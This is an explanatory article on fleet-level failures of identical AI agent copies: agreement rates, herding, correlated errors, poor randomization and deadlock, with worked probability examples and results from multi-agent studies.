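# Failures that appear only when many copies of one AI agent run together

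## What a fleet of copies is, and when a failure belongs to the fleet

An AI agent is an AI system that acts in a loop. It observes something, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. In most agents in 2026, a large language model chooses the actions. The model is a trained neural network, in effect a very large file of fixed numbers called weights, that takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, turns that text into actions such as running a command or editing a file. A robot or self-driving car uses the same loop, but its input comes from cameras and other sensors and its output is movement.

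A model's weights are a file that can serve any number of runs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cost of training can therefore be spread over millions of instances. Each running instance is a copy. It has the same model as the others but its own context, which consists of the instructions and inputs it has received in its current run and the history of its actions and their results. A fleet is many copies of the same agent running at the same time in a shared environment, such as a code repository, a warehouse or the streets of a city. A fleet failure arises from copies running together and would not occur if one copy did the same task alone.

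Fleets are already large. In June 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads the coding agent Claude Code at the AI company Anthropic, told a conference that he had been managing "maybe a few hundred" agents that morning, and that on some days he managed tens of thousands (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code ...*). A year and a half earlier, he said, developers were running one instance in one window. His remark doesn't make clear how many of his agents shared anything. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) gives a firmer figure of 1,000 agents, which worked for 28.7 hours on a single computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The robotaxi company Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Waymo's cars drive in several cities,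 so the relevant fleet for a blocked junction is the much smaller number of cars that can meet there.

### What copies share

All copies in a fleet have the same weights. They usually have the same scaffolding, standing instructions and tools, and often much of the same input, such as a shared repository, a shared task list, or an error message they all see on the same morning.

Copies can differ in context, chance and timing. Their contexts differ when the operator gives them different tasks, and diverge even when the tasks are the same, as each copy accumulates its own history. Chance plays a role because a language model outputs a probability for every possible next word, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw can stray from the most likely word. Timing matters because the environment changes while the copies work. A copy that reads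 the issue tracker two seconds after another may find the top issue already taken.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares groups of language model agents to networks of cooperating computers and lists "independence" among their shared properties. In the paper, the word means that each agent keeps its own local context and sees only part of the whole. It does not mean statistical independence, and an operator who confuses the two will badly overrate the fleet. Copies that receive the same input draw their actions from the same probability distribution. If that distribution is concentrated on one action, the copies act alike without communicating.

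Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, give this a simple form. They treat an agent as a mapping from an input to a distribution over actions, and define the agreement rate of two agents as the probability that independent draws from their distributions coincide. For two copies with the same input there is only one distribution, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ for the n possible actions, and so

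agreement rate = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

Suppose each copy chooses one of ten open tickets on a board. If the model has no preference, each ticket has probability 0.1, and two copies pick the same ticket 10% of the time. If the model gives the top ticket probability 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, two copies pick the same ticket about 83% of the time, and about 91 of a hundred copies choose the top one. Private contexts and separate random draws don't prevent these collisions, because all the draws come from the same lopsided distribution.

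Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) supports this principle with experiments on groups of the company's own models. Copies acted very similarly even when the range of possible actions was very large. In one run, 18 of 30 copies that started together gave a code branch the same name. But the principle applies only to copies with the same input, and even these can act differently because they share only a distribution of actions. The input is the whole context, so copies are most alike at their first step, before any of them has a history. An early difference may later cause two runs to diverge. Anthropic therefore expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, though still much less than people in the same situation.

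### Where likeness helps and where it hurts

Similarity between copies is useful when they all need to do the same thing. Forty copies that have to write dates in one format do best if they match, and they can do so without discussion. Similarity causes trouble in anti-coordination problems, where the group does best when its members choose differently.

Ballestero and colleagues compare the two cases using a coordination game, in which both players receive one point if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise, and a divergence game, in which they receive the point only if they choose different actions. The expected payoff is the agreement rate in the coordination game and one minus the agreement rate in the divergence game. Two copies of a deterministic agent with the same input always choose the same action, so they each get 1 in the coordination game and 0 in the divergence game.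 A player who picks uniformly at random among n options has an expected payoff of (n − 1)/n in the divergence game, whatever the other player does. With ten tickets that is 0.9, compared with about 0.17 for two copies of the lopsided agent above.

Even good randomization only partly keeps copies from choosing the same task. If two copies choose independently between two tasks, each picking the first with probability p, they end up on different tasks with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. To do better, the copies need a difference they can act on, such as "you are number 1" and "you are number 2". Symmetry breaking is the general term for using anything that gives identical copies a reason to act differently, such as a number, a role or a random draw.

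It is not yet clear to what extent stronger models avoid this problem. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models play against copies of themselves without communication. In two-player games, several small models with downloadable weights did well when matching choices were rewarded, but came close to the worst possible result in anti-coordination games, which reward different choices. Two stronger commercial models mostly did well at both. The researchers left these two models out of the games with four or more players because of the cost, and most of the small models did worse in those larger games.

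### Four ways a fleet goes wrong

Deadlock is a state in which each member of a group waits for something another member holds, so none can proceed. Suppose two copies of a coding agent both need to change a database schema and the module that reads it. One has locked the schema, the other has locked the module, and each waits for the other's lock. If both release their locks, pause for the same time and try again at the same moment, they may end up in livelock, a state in which copies keep reacting to one another without making progress.

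Contention is competition among copies for a resource that cannot serve all of them at once. Martin describes a case from before the Fermat run, when all the agents ran on one shared machine. The machine hit its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk or processor capacity ran out. A hundred unrelated programs can also fill a disk, so contention does not depend on the copies being alike, but their similarity makes it worse when copies that started together reach the same resource-heavy step at the same time.

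Herding is many copies taking the same option at once, and it comes about in two ways. Copies may independently choose alike. If twenty copies each pick a bug from the issue tracker, the bug that looks most urgent to one probably looks most urgent to all, and nineteen duplicate work. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes this in a cooking game where agents that act on the shared observation alone all go to the same station, and none prepares the ingredient that the station needs. Copies may also follow one another, which requires that they see what others chose. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend unfamiliar songs. Agents that saw the running count of earlier recommendations produced cascades that moved further and further from the songs' own appeal. Hiding the count would stop copies from following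 one another, but it wouldn't stop them from independently choosing the same bug.

Errors are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if the copies erred independently. Suppose forty copies migrate forty services, and the specification contains the date 03/04/2026. If one copy reads it as 4 March when the author meant 3 April, most of the others probably will too, and so will the forty-first copy that reviews the result. One measure of the damage is the effective number of copies, which is the number of independent copies that would provide as much information as the correlated ones. Forty copies that always agree have an effective number of one, so a vote among them provides no more information than a single copy's answer.

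The same exposure exists outside any single fleet. Monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one model or algorithm, can make results worse even if the model is as good as the alternatives. Ballestero and colleagues model a simplified labor market in which two firms use AI agents to screen applicants, and half of the applicants are highly productive. Of those hired, 73% are highly productive when the agents look at different, equally informative documents, compared with 69% when both look at the same document.

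### The single-copy test

When a fleet fails, the first step is to find out whether the copies themselves or their number caused the failure. The test is to run one copy alone with the same task, instructions, tools and starting state. If the failure disappears, it belongs to the fleet. A lone copy takes both locks, finishes and releases them, and it has the machine to itself. In the case of herding, a lone copy still picks the top bug, but that is now the right choice. Its behavior is the same and only the consequence has changed, so one copy's log will not reveal the problem.

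Hammond and colleagues use nearly the same limit, excluding any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system.

The test takes more than one run because copies act partly by chance. Suppose a failure occurs in one fleet run in ten. If a lone copy failed just as often, a single run would still be clean 90% of the time, but thirty runs in a row would all be clean only about 4% of the time. The lone copy should also get the same share of the work it had in the fleet. If it gets the whole fleet's load, it may fill the disk by itself, and testers would then mistake a fleet failure for a fault in the copy.

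A clean result in a small test can help explain a failure that has already happened, but it doesn't predict how a larger fleet will behave. In the simulations of *HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for agents that call the same model service, five uncoordinated agents all finished their sessions, but with ten or more the failure rate was 72–100%. These rates are pessimistic because the simulated agents quit at the first error they could not recover from, but the jump between five and ten agents shows that a small test can miss failures that appear in a larger deployment.

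A failure that disappears when only one copy runs does not show that the model itself is at fault. *DPBench* (2026) had five copies of one Gemini model claim shared resources simultaneously. They deadlocked in every run with a minimal prompt, but in none when prompted to randomize the moment at which they committed.

Correlated errors need a different reading of the test for whether a failure belongs to the fleet, because a lone copy makes these errors too. In a fleet, all the copies make them at once. Suppose a model is always right on 90% of inputs and wrong with probability 0.9 on the other 10%. A single copy errs on 9% of inputs. If two copies erred independently, both would be wrong on 0.81% of inputs. In fact both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.9² = 8.1%, ten times as many. The copies still err independently on any given input, but their errors are correlated across inputs because the same inputs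 are hard for both. The relevant comparison is therefore between the rate at which two copies err on the same input and the square of the rate at which one errs. If an operator relies on the second copy to catch the first one's mistakes, the difference between 0.81% and 8.1% may decide whether the fleet is fit to run.

### Equals, and teams with roles

In a fleet of equals, every copy has the same standing and instructions, while in a team the copies have different roles, which the operator usually assigns through the prompt. The Fermat run was a team in which one lead split up the problem and 999 helpers expected it to give them work. A copy's role is part of its context, so different roles break the symmetry between copies. A copy told to test and a copy told to write code no longer draw from the same distribution.

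A fleet is still a fleet when its copies have different roles, though. The 999 helpers were still equals, and they needed a shared database to claim tasks. A reviewer with the same weights as the author may still have the author's blind spots. A hierarchy does not guarantee better work either. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a game, prescribing roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference. Most failures in a fleet arise between peers. Anthropic finds that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another like a tool, with a defined request and a defined answer, but struggle to work together as long-lived peers.

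### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation is wanted. They call a failure to cooperate miscoordination if the agents share a goal and conflict if their goals differ. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between sellers in a market.

A fleet that works for one operator on one job mostly faces miscoordination, such as deadlock over two files or twenty fixes for one bug. Hammond and colleagues use this term only when agents have identical preferences over outcomes. Copies told to "get your own job through the queue" don't meet that condition. They are rivals despite their identical instructions, because each is trying to get a different job through, so a jammed queue counts as conflict. Changing the wording of a prompt can therefore move a fleet from one category to the other.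 Collusion becomes possible when copies act for competing sellers, or when one copy is supposed to check another.

The authors thought in 2025 that miscoordination would tend to ease as models got better at communicating and at reasoning about others, but that conflict and collusion might get worse. They noted that if agents have the same preferences and can talk, one can announce its action and the rest can follow. Identical copies that start at the same moment still face the symmetry problem, because this doesn't settle which one announces. Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that coordination does not naturally emerge from stronger intelligence. The commercial models' good results in two-player games support the more hopeful view, but only for pairs, not for fleets.

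Correlated errors fit none of the three categories, since copies can make the same mistake without needing to cooperate or compete. Hammond and colleagues instead list them as "homogeneity and correlated failures" under network effects, one of their seven risk factors. They propose diversifying the agents and their underlying models, monitoring for correlated behavior, and rolling out new models and updates gradually.

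## Measuring how alike the copies act

An operator can measure the agreement rate before running a fleet, using only repeated calls to the model. The procedure has five steps.

1. Pick a decision the fleet will really face, such as which ticket to take or whether to retry a failed request, and save the whole context that a copy would have at that moment.
2. Send this context to many copies in separate calls, with the settings and tools of the real fleet.
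3. Reduce each answer to the action it amounts to, so that two wordings of one choice count as one, and count how many pairs of copies agree.
4. Repeat with other inputs of the same kind, such as another ticket list, another error message or another date.
5. Work out how often the copies take each action on average over all the inputs, and compare the observed agreement with what independent choices at those average rates would give.

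For the third step, Ballestero and colleagues count the pairs of copies that choose the same action. If m of N copies choose a particular action, that action contributes m(m − 1) of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs, and the agreement rate is the sum of these fractions over all actions. In Anthropic's experiment, 18 of 30 copies gave a branch the same name, which accounts for 18 × 17 of the 30 × 29 pairs. The agreement rate in that run was therefore at least 35%, whatever the other twelve copies did.

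The fourth step matters because correlation can't be measured from a single input. Copies given the same input have the same probability of taking each action, as Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) note about agents choosing between two servers in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. But each copy samples its action separately, so high agreement on one input shows only that one action is much more likely than the others. Correlation appears across inputs, when all the copies act on some inputs and all hold back on others.

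For a yes-or-no decision the difference is easy to write down. Let p be the probability that a copy acts, averaged over all inputs, and let V be the variance of that probability from one input to the next. Then

average agreement = p² + (1 − p)² + 2V

The first two terms give the rate at which independent copies would agree, and 2V is the excess. Suppose copies act a third of the time on average. If each copy acts with probability 1/3 on every input, V is zero and two copies agree 56% of the time. If every copy acts on the same third of the inputs and none acts on the rest, V is 2/9 and two copies always agree. The average rate is the same in both cases, so an operator who monitors only the average will not notice the difference.

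Larger groups need a second measure, the unanimity rate, which is the share of groups in which all copies act or none does. If four independent copies each act with probability 1/3, all four act with probability (1/3)⁴ = 1/81 and none acts with probability (2/3)⁴ = 16/81, so about 21% of groups should be unanimous. For ten such copies, the expected rate is under 2%, so unanimity is much stronger evidence of correlation in a group of ten than in a group of four. Measuring the rate takes a fair number of groups, because with 64 groups of four, chance alone can move the result about ten percentage points either way.

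The share of groups expected to be unanimous if copies act independently depends on their average rate of acting. Four independent copies that each act 95% of the time will all make the same choice in 81% of groups. That much agreement is consistent with independence, though the 95% rate may itself be badly wrong.

### How alike copies are when nothing depends on it

In November 2025, Ballestero and colleagues ran the test on open questions, asking 16 models and 301 people to name a city, a color, a flower and nine other things. When nothing depended on the answer, two copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time on average, and two people agreed 14% of the time. When the researchers rewarded matching answers, agreement rose to 72% among copies and 31% among people. When they rewarded different answers, it fell to 27% among copies and 4% among people.

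Agreement varied widely around these averages, depending on the model. Two copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed more than 90% of the time, whether they were rewarded for agreeing or for differing. Copies of three models that reason at length before answering, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, agreed only 11–14% of the time when they had to differ. All of these models are now at least a year old, so the method is more useful to an operator than the figures. Raising the temperature lowered agreement, but people were still better at diverging even when the researchers used the highest setting each model allowed. People also remained better when the researchers gave each copy the age, occupation and education of a different human participant.

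Copies also act alike in open-ended work. Anthropic held a writers' workshop in which agents received no guidance on subject matter, and in several runs more than one agent titled its first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the company asked a swarm of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

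These examples are weak measurements. Anthropic gives no count for the story titles and did not have people do the same tasks for comparison. Some agreement is also unsurprising, since the shared branch name was "mvp-game-loop" and the task was to build a game. The examples do show that an operator might look for collisions in names, first steps, and any choice the instructions leave open.

### When a shared input decides for everyone

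Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) make the clearest use of the full test, with inputs that vary, in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*. They put copies in groups of four and had each decide, without communicating, whether to participate in an unspecified activity. The group's goal was to minimize (f − q)², where f is the share of copies that participated and q is the target share. The prompt did not ask for random choices, but it did contain an irrelevant identifier, a long random number of the kind that software attaches to users, records and requests.

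The researchers set a target of 1/3 and ran 64 groups in each of several conditions that differed only in the identifying line. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The last column gives the unanimity expected if copies acted independently at the observed participation rate.

| What each copy saw | Average participation | Mean loss (f − q)² | Unanimous groups | Expected if independent |
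|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own random identifier | 36% | 0.041 | 13% | 18% |
| Its own random number | 33% | 0.051 | 20% | 21% |
| One identifier shared by the group | 36% | 0.211 | 91% | 19% |
| Its own time-stamped identifier | 95% | 0.385 | 78% | 81% |

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved almost the same way. Under a shared identifier, 88% of groups were unanimous, and under time-stamped identifiers, participation was 93%.

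One rule accounts for both failures. The identifier is a number between 0 and 2¹²⁸, written as 32 hexadecimal digits, so dividing it by 2¹²⁸ gives a fraction between 0 and 1. The copies' choices mostly fitted the rule "participate if this fraction is below the target". Under this rule, with a target of 1/3, a copy participates if the identifier begins with 2 but not if it begins with b. Ezaki and colleagues offer the rule as a description of the behavior and do not claim that the models carry out the division internally.

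The rule works well when each copy has its own random identifier, and about a third of copies participate. When four copies see the same identifier, they all make the same choice, so either all four participate or none do. The average participation rate over many groups is still about a third, because about a third of identifiers fall below the threshold.

Time-stamped identifiers instead make the average participation rate wrong. The common format UUIDv7 begins with the time of creation in milliseconds, so identifiers created at about the same time have the same leading digits. For those created in September 2026, the fraction is about 1/157, far below 1/3, so nearly every copy participates. Each copy's identifier is unique, but the digits that make it unique come too late in the number to affect the rule. The table shows why an operator needs both measurements. Independent copies with 95%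 participation would also produce the alarming-looking 78% unanimity, so the fault is in the participation rate.

If n independent copies each participate with probability q, the expected loss is q(1 − q)/n, which is 0.056 for four copies at q = 1/3. If all the copies follow the same die roll, the expected loss is q(1 − q), or 0.222, which is close to the observed loss of 0.211. Perfect alignment therefore multiplies the expected loss by n, which is four in these groups and would be a hundred in a fleet of a hundred copies.

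Not every model followed the rule. GPT-6 Luna mixed the threshold with a divisibility test, and only 33% of its groups were unanimous under a shared identifier. In single-copy tests, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 followed neither rule when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning seems to lead a model to look in its context for something it can use as a source of randomness.

The results from single copies also let the researchers predict most of what the groups would do, which helps an operator who cannot afford to run many groups. But the predictions failed when the identifiers were the numbers 1 to 4. Under the threshold rule, nearly every copy would have participated, but the copies of GPT-6 Sol numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4 participated in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups. Renaming the field from "agent_id" to "record_id" alone cut the unanimity of GPT-6 Sol's groups to 59%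 and made Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly stop participating. An operator should therefore run the test with the identifiers, labels and formats that the fleet will see.

### Telling copies to randomize

The original prompt did not include an instruction to choose randomly, so Ezaki and colleagues added a sentence telling each agent to participate with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the others. With a shared identifier, 61% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with the 18% and 40% expected if copies had chosen independently at the observed participation rates. When the researchers kept the sentence but removed the identifier, GPT-6 Sol participated in 3% of its answers and Gemini in none. The instruction weakened the correlation but gave the copies no new source of randomness, and without an identifier they almost always chose the more likely option,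 which was not to participate. A second task, in which models had to pick cases at random, showed that such choices can also be predictable to anyone who knows the rule.

The problem extends beyond identifiers. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability, and repeated the request in 1,024 separate calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each chose one of the servers only about once in a thousand calls. Sampling words at random gives the requested odds only if the model assigns the words the right probabilities, and it does not do this reliably even when it states the right policy in its reasoning.

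The training that turns a base model into an assistant appears to make this worse. Gu and colleagues asked the small model Qwen3-8B for a random digit, without letting it reason, and measured the probability it gave each one. It gave one digit 66% and another 31%, while the base version gave no digit more than 14%. Summing the squares of all the digits' probabilities gives the chance that two copies name the same digit, which is about 54% for the assistant and about 11% for the base version.

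Newer models still have this problem. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (Wang, 2026) gave four models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a rule from physics that fixes the probability of each of two states. All four returned the more probable state every time, although two of them worked out the correct probability in their reasoning. One model wrote, "I have no random number generator here". When Wang supplied a random number through a tool, the models' choices followed the rule. Similarly, in all 768 answers from Ezaki and colleagues' groups, each copy participated exactly when its own random number was below 1/3.

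Wang also tested whether a copy repeats its answer when its situation stays the same. Twelve copies moved along a three-lane track, some in each direction, and each saw only the cells nearby. Occasionally a copy was blocked and faced exactly the same situation in the next round. In those cases, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its answer about half the time and GPT-6.2 Astra about one time in twenty. Two copies of GPT-6.2 Astra that meet head-on with identical views are therefore likely to stay blocked. An operator who replaces one model with another should repeat the agreement test, even if the new model is better at the task.

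### Copies that know they are copies

Agents that are alike could in principle benefit from reasoning about their similarity. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter proposed a solution he called superrationality. Players who know that they reason alike also know that they will make the same choice, so they need to compare only the outcomes in which their choices match. Of these, mutual cooperation is better for both, so they cooperate. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that this requires only that both players apply the same logic to the same assumptions. The argument is controversial because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

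Superrationality is little help in an anti-coordination problem, where players must choose differently to succeed. A player who knows that the other will make the same choice knows only that both will fail. Identical players can then only randomize, which language models do badly.

In their self-play games, Sinishaw and colleagues told each copy that the other players ran the same model. They scored the results on a scale where −1 is the worst possible outcome, 0 is the Nash equilibrium, at which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and +1 is the best joint outcome. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored 0.7–0.9 in games that reward joint effort. In anti-coordination games, which reward players for choosing different actions, Gemma 3 12B and two related models scored below −0.5, far worse than players randomizing independently would. In both kinds of game, identical reasoning led the copies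 to the same action. Among the downloadable models, larger ones did not consistently score better than smaller ones.

The researchers left the two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, out of the larger team games. With two players, Gemini reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven game types. Most of the models that did play in teams fell below the equilibrium in nearly every game type once each agent had three actions to choose from.

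Models respond differently to being told that another agent is like them. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a similarity score for the other player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. With no mention of similarity, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. As the score rose from 0% to 100%, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, most of them switching between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but less and less as the score rose further, and never at 100%, the score for a true copy. This kind of cooperation was much harder to get with more than two players.

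Knowing that they face a copy barely helps models give different answers. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that the other player was identical to them, agreement in the task that rewards different answers fell by two percentage points. Trying to predict the other copy does not help either. In the experiments in *Theory of Scene*, an agent that predicted its double was as unsure of the double's target as of its own, and predicting could even separate agents that needed to meet.

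Even when a good outcome depends on agents making the same choice, acting alike does not guarantee it. Anthropic had agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and let them communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which cut everyone's rewards. Operators who add a line such as "the other agents are copies of you" to the prompt therefore have to measure its effect, as they would for any other input.

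### The wording of a shared state

Copies in a fleet often act on a common report, such as a status page, a queue length or a map of where the others are. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) varied only how the report describes the state. They placed 17 agents on a circle and did not tell them to line up. At each step, every agent read where the others were relative to itself and chose to advance, stay or move back. A simulator then moved them all at the same time.

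The report came in three forms: a six-number summary of the overall pattern, a 24-bin histogram labeled by bin centers, and the same histogram labeled by bin edges. When moves drew agents toward their chosen direction, GPT-5.4 mini agents ended closely aligned in all twelve runs with the summary and in none of the 24 with a histogram. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern when each move covered a larger distance, with agents aligning in all twelve histogram runs and none of the six summary runs. No format keeps copies apart in general, and one that does so with one model may synchronize copies of another.

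Part of this could be because the summary leaves out detail that the histograms keep. To separate the effect of missing detail from the effect of presentation, the researchers froze 48 states from these runs and showed each one to GPT-5.4 mini in all three forms. On average, changing the form shifted 34% of the probability from one action to another, compared with 9% between repeated measurements of the same form. The two histograms, which contain the same numbers under different labels, still differed by 29%. Adding irrelevant text to the numerical summary without changing its values shifted 41%.

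An operator who redesigns a status page or adds a paragraph to the standing instructions has therefore changed the fleet's behavior, so the old agreement rates no longer describe it and the operator should rerun the test with the new text. It is uncertain how far the effect carries over to fleets doing real work. The agents on the circle had no goal and no memory, each condition had only six starting positions, and both models were small. Ezaki and colleagues also tried the padded summary only on frozen states, so it is still unknown whether irrelevant text alone can make an interacting group start or stop acting in step.

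## Preventing deadlock over locks and other exclusive resources

Deadlock is older than AI agents, because ordinary programs that share files and disks can block one another in the same way. In *System Deadlocks* (1971), Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani surveyed what designers of operating systems had learned about it. They listed four conditions that all hold whenever a deadlock occurs:

- Mutual exclusion: a resource serves only one copy at a time.
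- Hold and wait: a copy keeps what it has while it waits for more.
- No preemption: nothing can take a resource away from a copy before the copy has finished with it.
- Circular wait: the copies form a ring in which each holds something that the next one wants.

Deadlock requires four conditions at once: only one copy can use a resource at a time, copies keep what they hold while waiting for more, resources can't be forcibly taken from them, and the copies wait on each other in a circle. Every way of preventing deadlock removes at least one of these conditions. Checking each copy's needs separately will not reveal the danger because, as Coffman and colleagues point out, tasks can deadlock even when no single task needs more than the system has.

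A circular wait shows up as a loop when you draw an arrow from each waiting copy to the copy that holds what it needs. For example, copy A holds the database schema and needs the login module, B holds the login module and needs the test server, and C holds the test server and needs the schema. D holds nothing and also needs the schema. Starting from D, the arrows lead to A, B, C and back to A, so A, B and C are in deadlock and D is stuck behind them. If the path had ended at a copy that was still working, the others would only have been in a queue. If each copy waits for one lock at a time, it has only one outgoing arrow, and a short program can follow the arrows every few seconds. Coffman and colleagues draw the same graph with resources rather than tasks as the points.

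A cycle proves a deadlock only when there is one resource of each kind. Suppose a fleet has two interchangeable test servers and one database. Agent A holds a server and is waiting for the database, agent B holds the database and is waiting for a server, and agent C is running its tests on the other server. A and B form a cycle, but when C finishes, B can take its server, finish, and release the database to A. Coffman and colleagues give a procedure for such cases. It finds a task whose outstanding request the free resources can satisfy, assumes that the task finishes and returns everything it holds, and repeats until it finds no more such tasks. Any tasks still unfinished are deadlocked.

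### Five copies and five forks

According to the course notes *Dining Philosophers*, Edsger Dijkstra devised the standard example of deadlock in 1965, and Tony Hoare gave it its present wording. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. Five copies of a coding agent would be in the same position if each had to edit two files, one shared with each neighbor.

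The copies are numbered 1 to 5 around the table, and each copy's left fork has the same number as the copy. Copy 1 sits between forks 1 and 2, and copy 5 between forks 5 and 1. Every copy takes its left fork, waits for its right fork, eats, and puts both back.

1. All five copies find their left fork free and take it, which leaves no fork on the table.
2. Copy 1 now wants fork 2, which copy 2 holds. Copy 2 wants fork 3, and so on around to copy 5, which wants fork 1.
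3. Each copy waits for the next. The arrows run from 1 to 2, 3, 4, 5 and back to 1.

The rule works for a copy alone at the table. It also works for five copies if copy 1 happens to pick up both forks before its neighbors move, so a fleet may run for a long time before it deadlocks. Deadlock is more likely when the copies start together and take about the same time over each step.

### Why identical copies cannot break the tie

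A cleverer rule doesn't solve the problem if all the copies follow it, start in the same state and never act at random. Angluin (1980), in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors*, proved a similar result for processes in a ring that try to elect a leader. The textbook chapter *Leader election* gives the argument. Processes in the same state send the same messages, so in a symmetric ring they also receive the same messages and move to the same next state. This repeats in every round, so if one declares itself leader, all of them do so at the same moment.

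Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved the matching result for the philosophers, assuming that no central process or shared memory helps them. In plain steps:

1. Let the copies act one after another around the table, one action each, and then start again at copy 1. At the start, every copy is in the same state and the table looks the same from every seat.
2. All the copies have reached the same point in the same rule, so each attempts the same action. If that action is to reach for a fork, all reach to the same side. No two copies touch the same fork in that round, so no copy's action changes the result of another's.
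3. Every copy gets the same result, and the round ends as symmetrically as it began.
4. If one copy held both its forks at the end of a round, all five would. That would take ten forks, and there are only five. Nobody ever eats.

The proof shows that no shared deterministic rule can guarantee success. It relies on an unlucky order of events, so some runs may still succeed. Copies of a language model are not fully deterministic, but they can come close. If each takes the left fork first 99% of the time, all five do so in about 95% of runs.

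Random choice is one way to prevent deadlock. In Lehmann and Rabin's algorithm, a hungry philosopher picks the left or right fork with equal probability, waits until it is free and takes it. If the other fork is free, the philosopher takes it and eats. Otherwise, the philosopher puts the first fork back and picks again at random. The probability of deadlock is zero, even if an adversary who knows all past picks decides who moves next.

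The algorithm needs both parts. Without the draw, philosophers who put their forks back could keep repeating the same moves together. If they drew but never put forks back, all five would still draw the same side one time in sixteen and then wait forever. The algorithm is also reasonably fast. PRISM's *Randomised Dining Philosophers* reports a bound by Lynch, Saias and Segala: whenever someone is hungry, the probability that someone eats within 13 time units is at least 1/8, where one unit is the longest a hungry philosopher waits for a turn to act. The bound does not guarantee that any particular philosopher eats. One can starve under this algorithm, and Lehmann and Rabin needed a more elaborate version to prevent that.

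The proof also doesn't apply if the forks are numbered and each copy must take the lower-numbered of its two forks first, because this rule makes the positions different. Copies 1 to 4 still start on the left, but copy 5 sits between forks 5 and 1 and must start with fork 1, on its right. A circular wait is then impossible, because each copy would have to hold a lower-numbered fork than the one it was waiting for, and the numbers can't keep rising around the ring and return to where they started.

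Chandy and Misra (1984) say that settling a conflict over a resource requires a way to distinguish the competing processes and a fair outcome. Giving the processes fixed numbers distinguishes them but does not make the outcome fair.

### Language models at the table

In *DPBench*, Najmul Hasan and Prashanth BusiReddyGari had copies of one language model play the philosophers. At each of up to 30 time steps, a copy saw the state of its two forks and its own meals and chose to grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release or wait. A copy that held both forks at the end of a step ate and put them back automatically. The default prompt explained what deadlock is and told the copies to avoid it, but didn't say how. The table shows how often groups of five deadlocked without communicating.

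| Player | Deadlock when all act at once | 95% interval | Deadlock when taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 11–47% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 34–74% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 48–86% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 59–88% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 74–97% | 0% |
| Random legal moves | 13% | 5–30% | 0% |

Random play deadlocked least when all acted at once, though the difference from GPT-5.2 could be chance. Random players share no habit that would synchronize their actions. But GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 groups averaged about 0.45 meals per step, compared with 0.30 for random play, so a fleet can be more productive on average and still deadlock more often.

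The researchers then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash and changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Deadlock | Group meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |
| Instruction to predict the neighbors | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to hold back for a turn or two at times | 0% | 0.28 |
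| Rule for which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten copies instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

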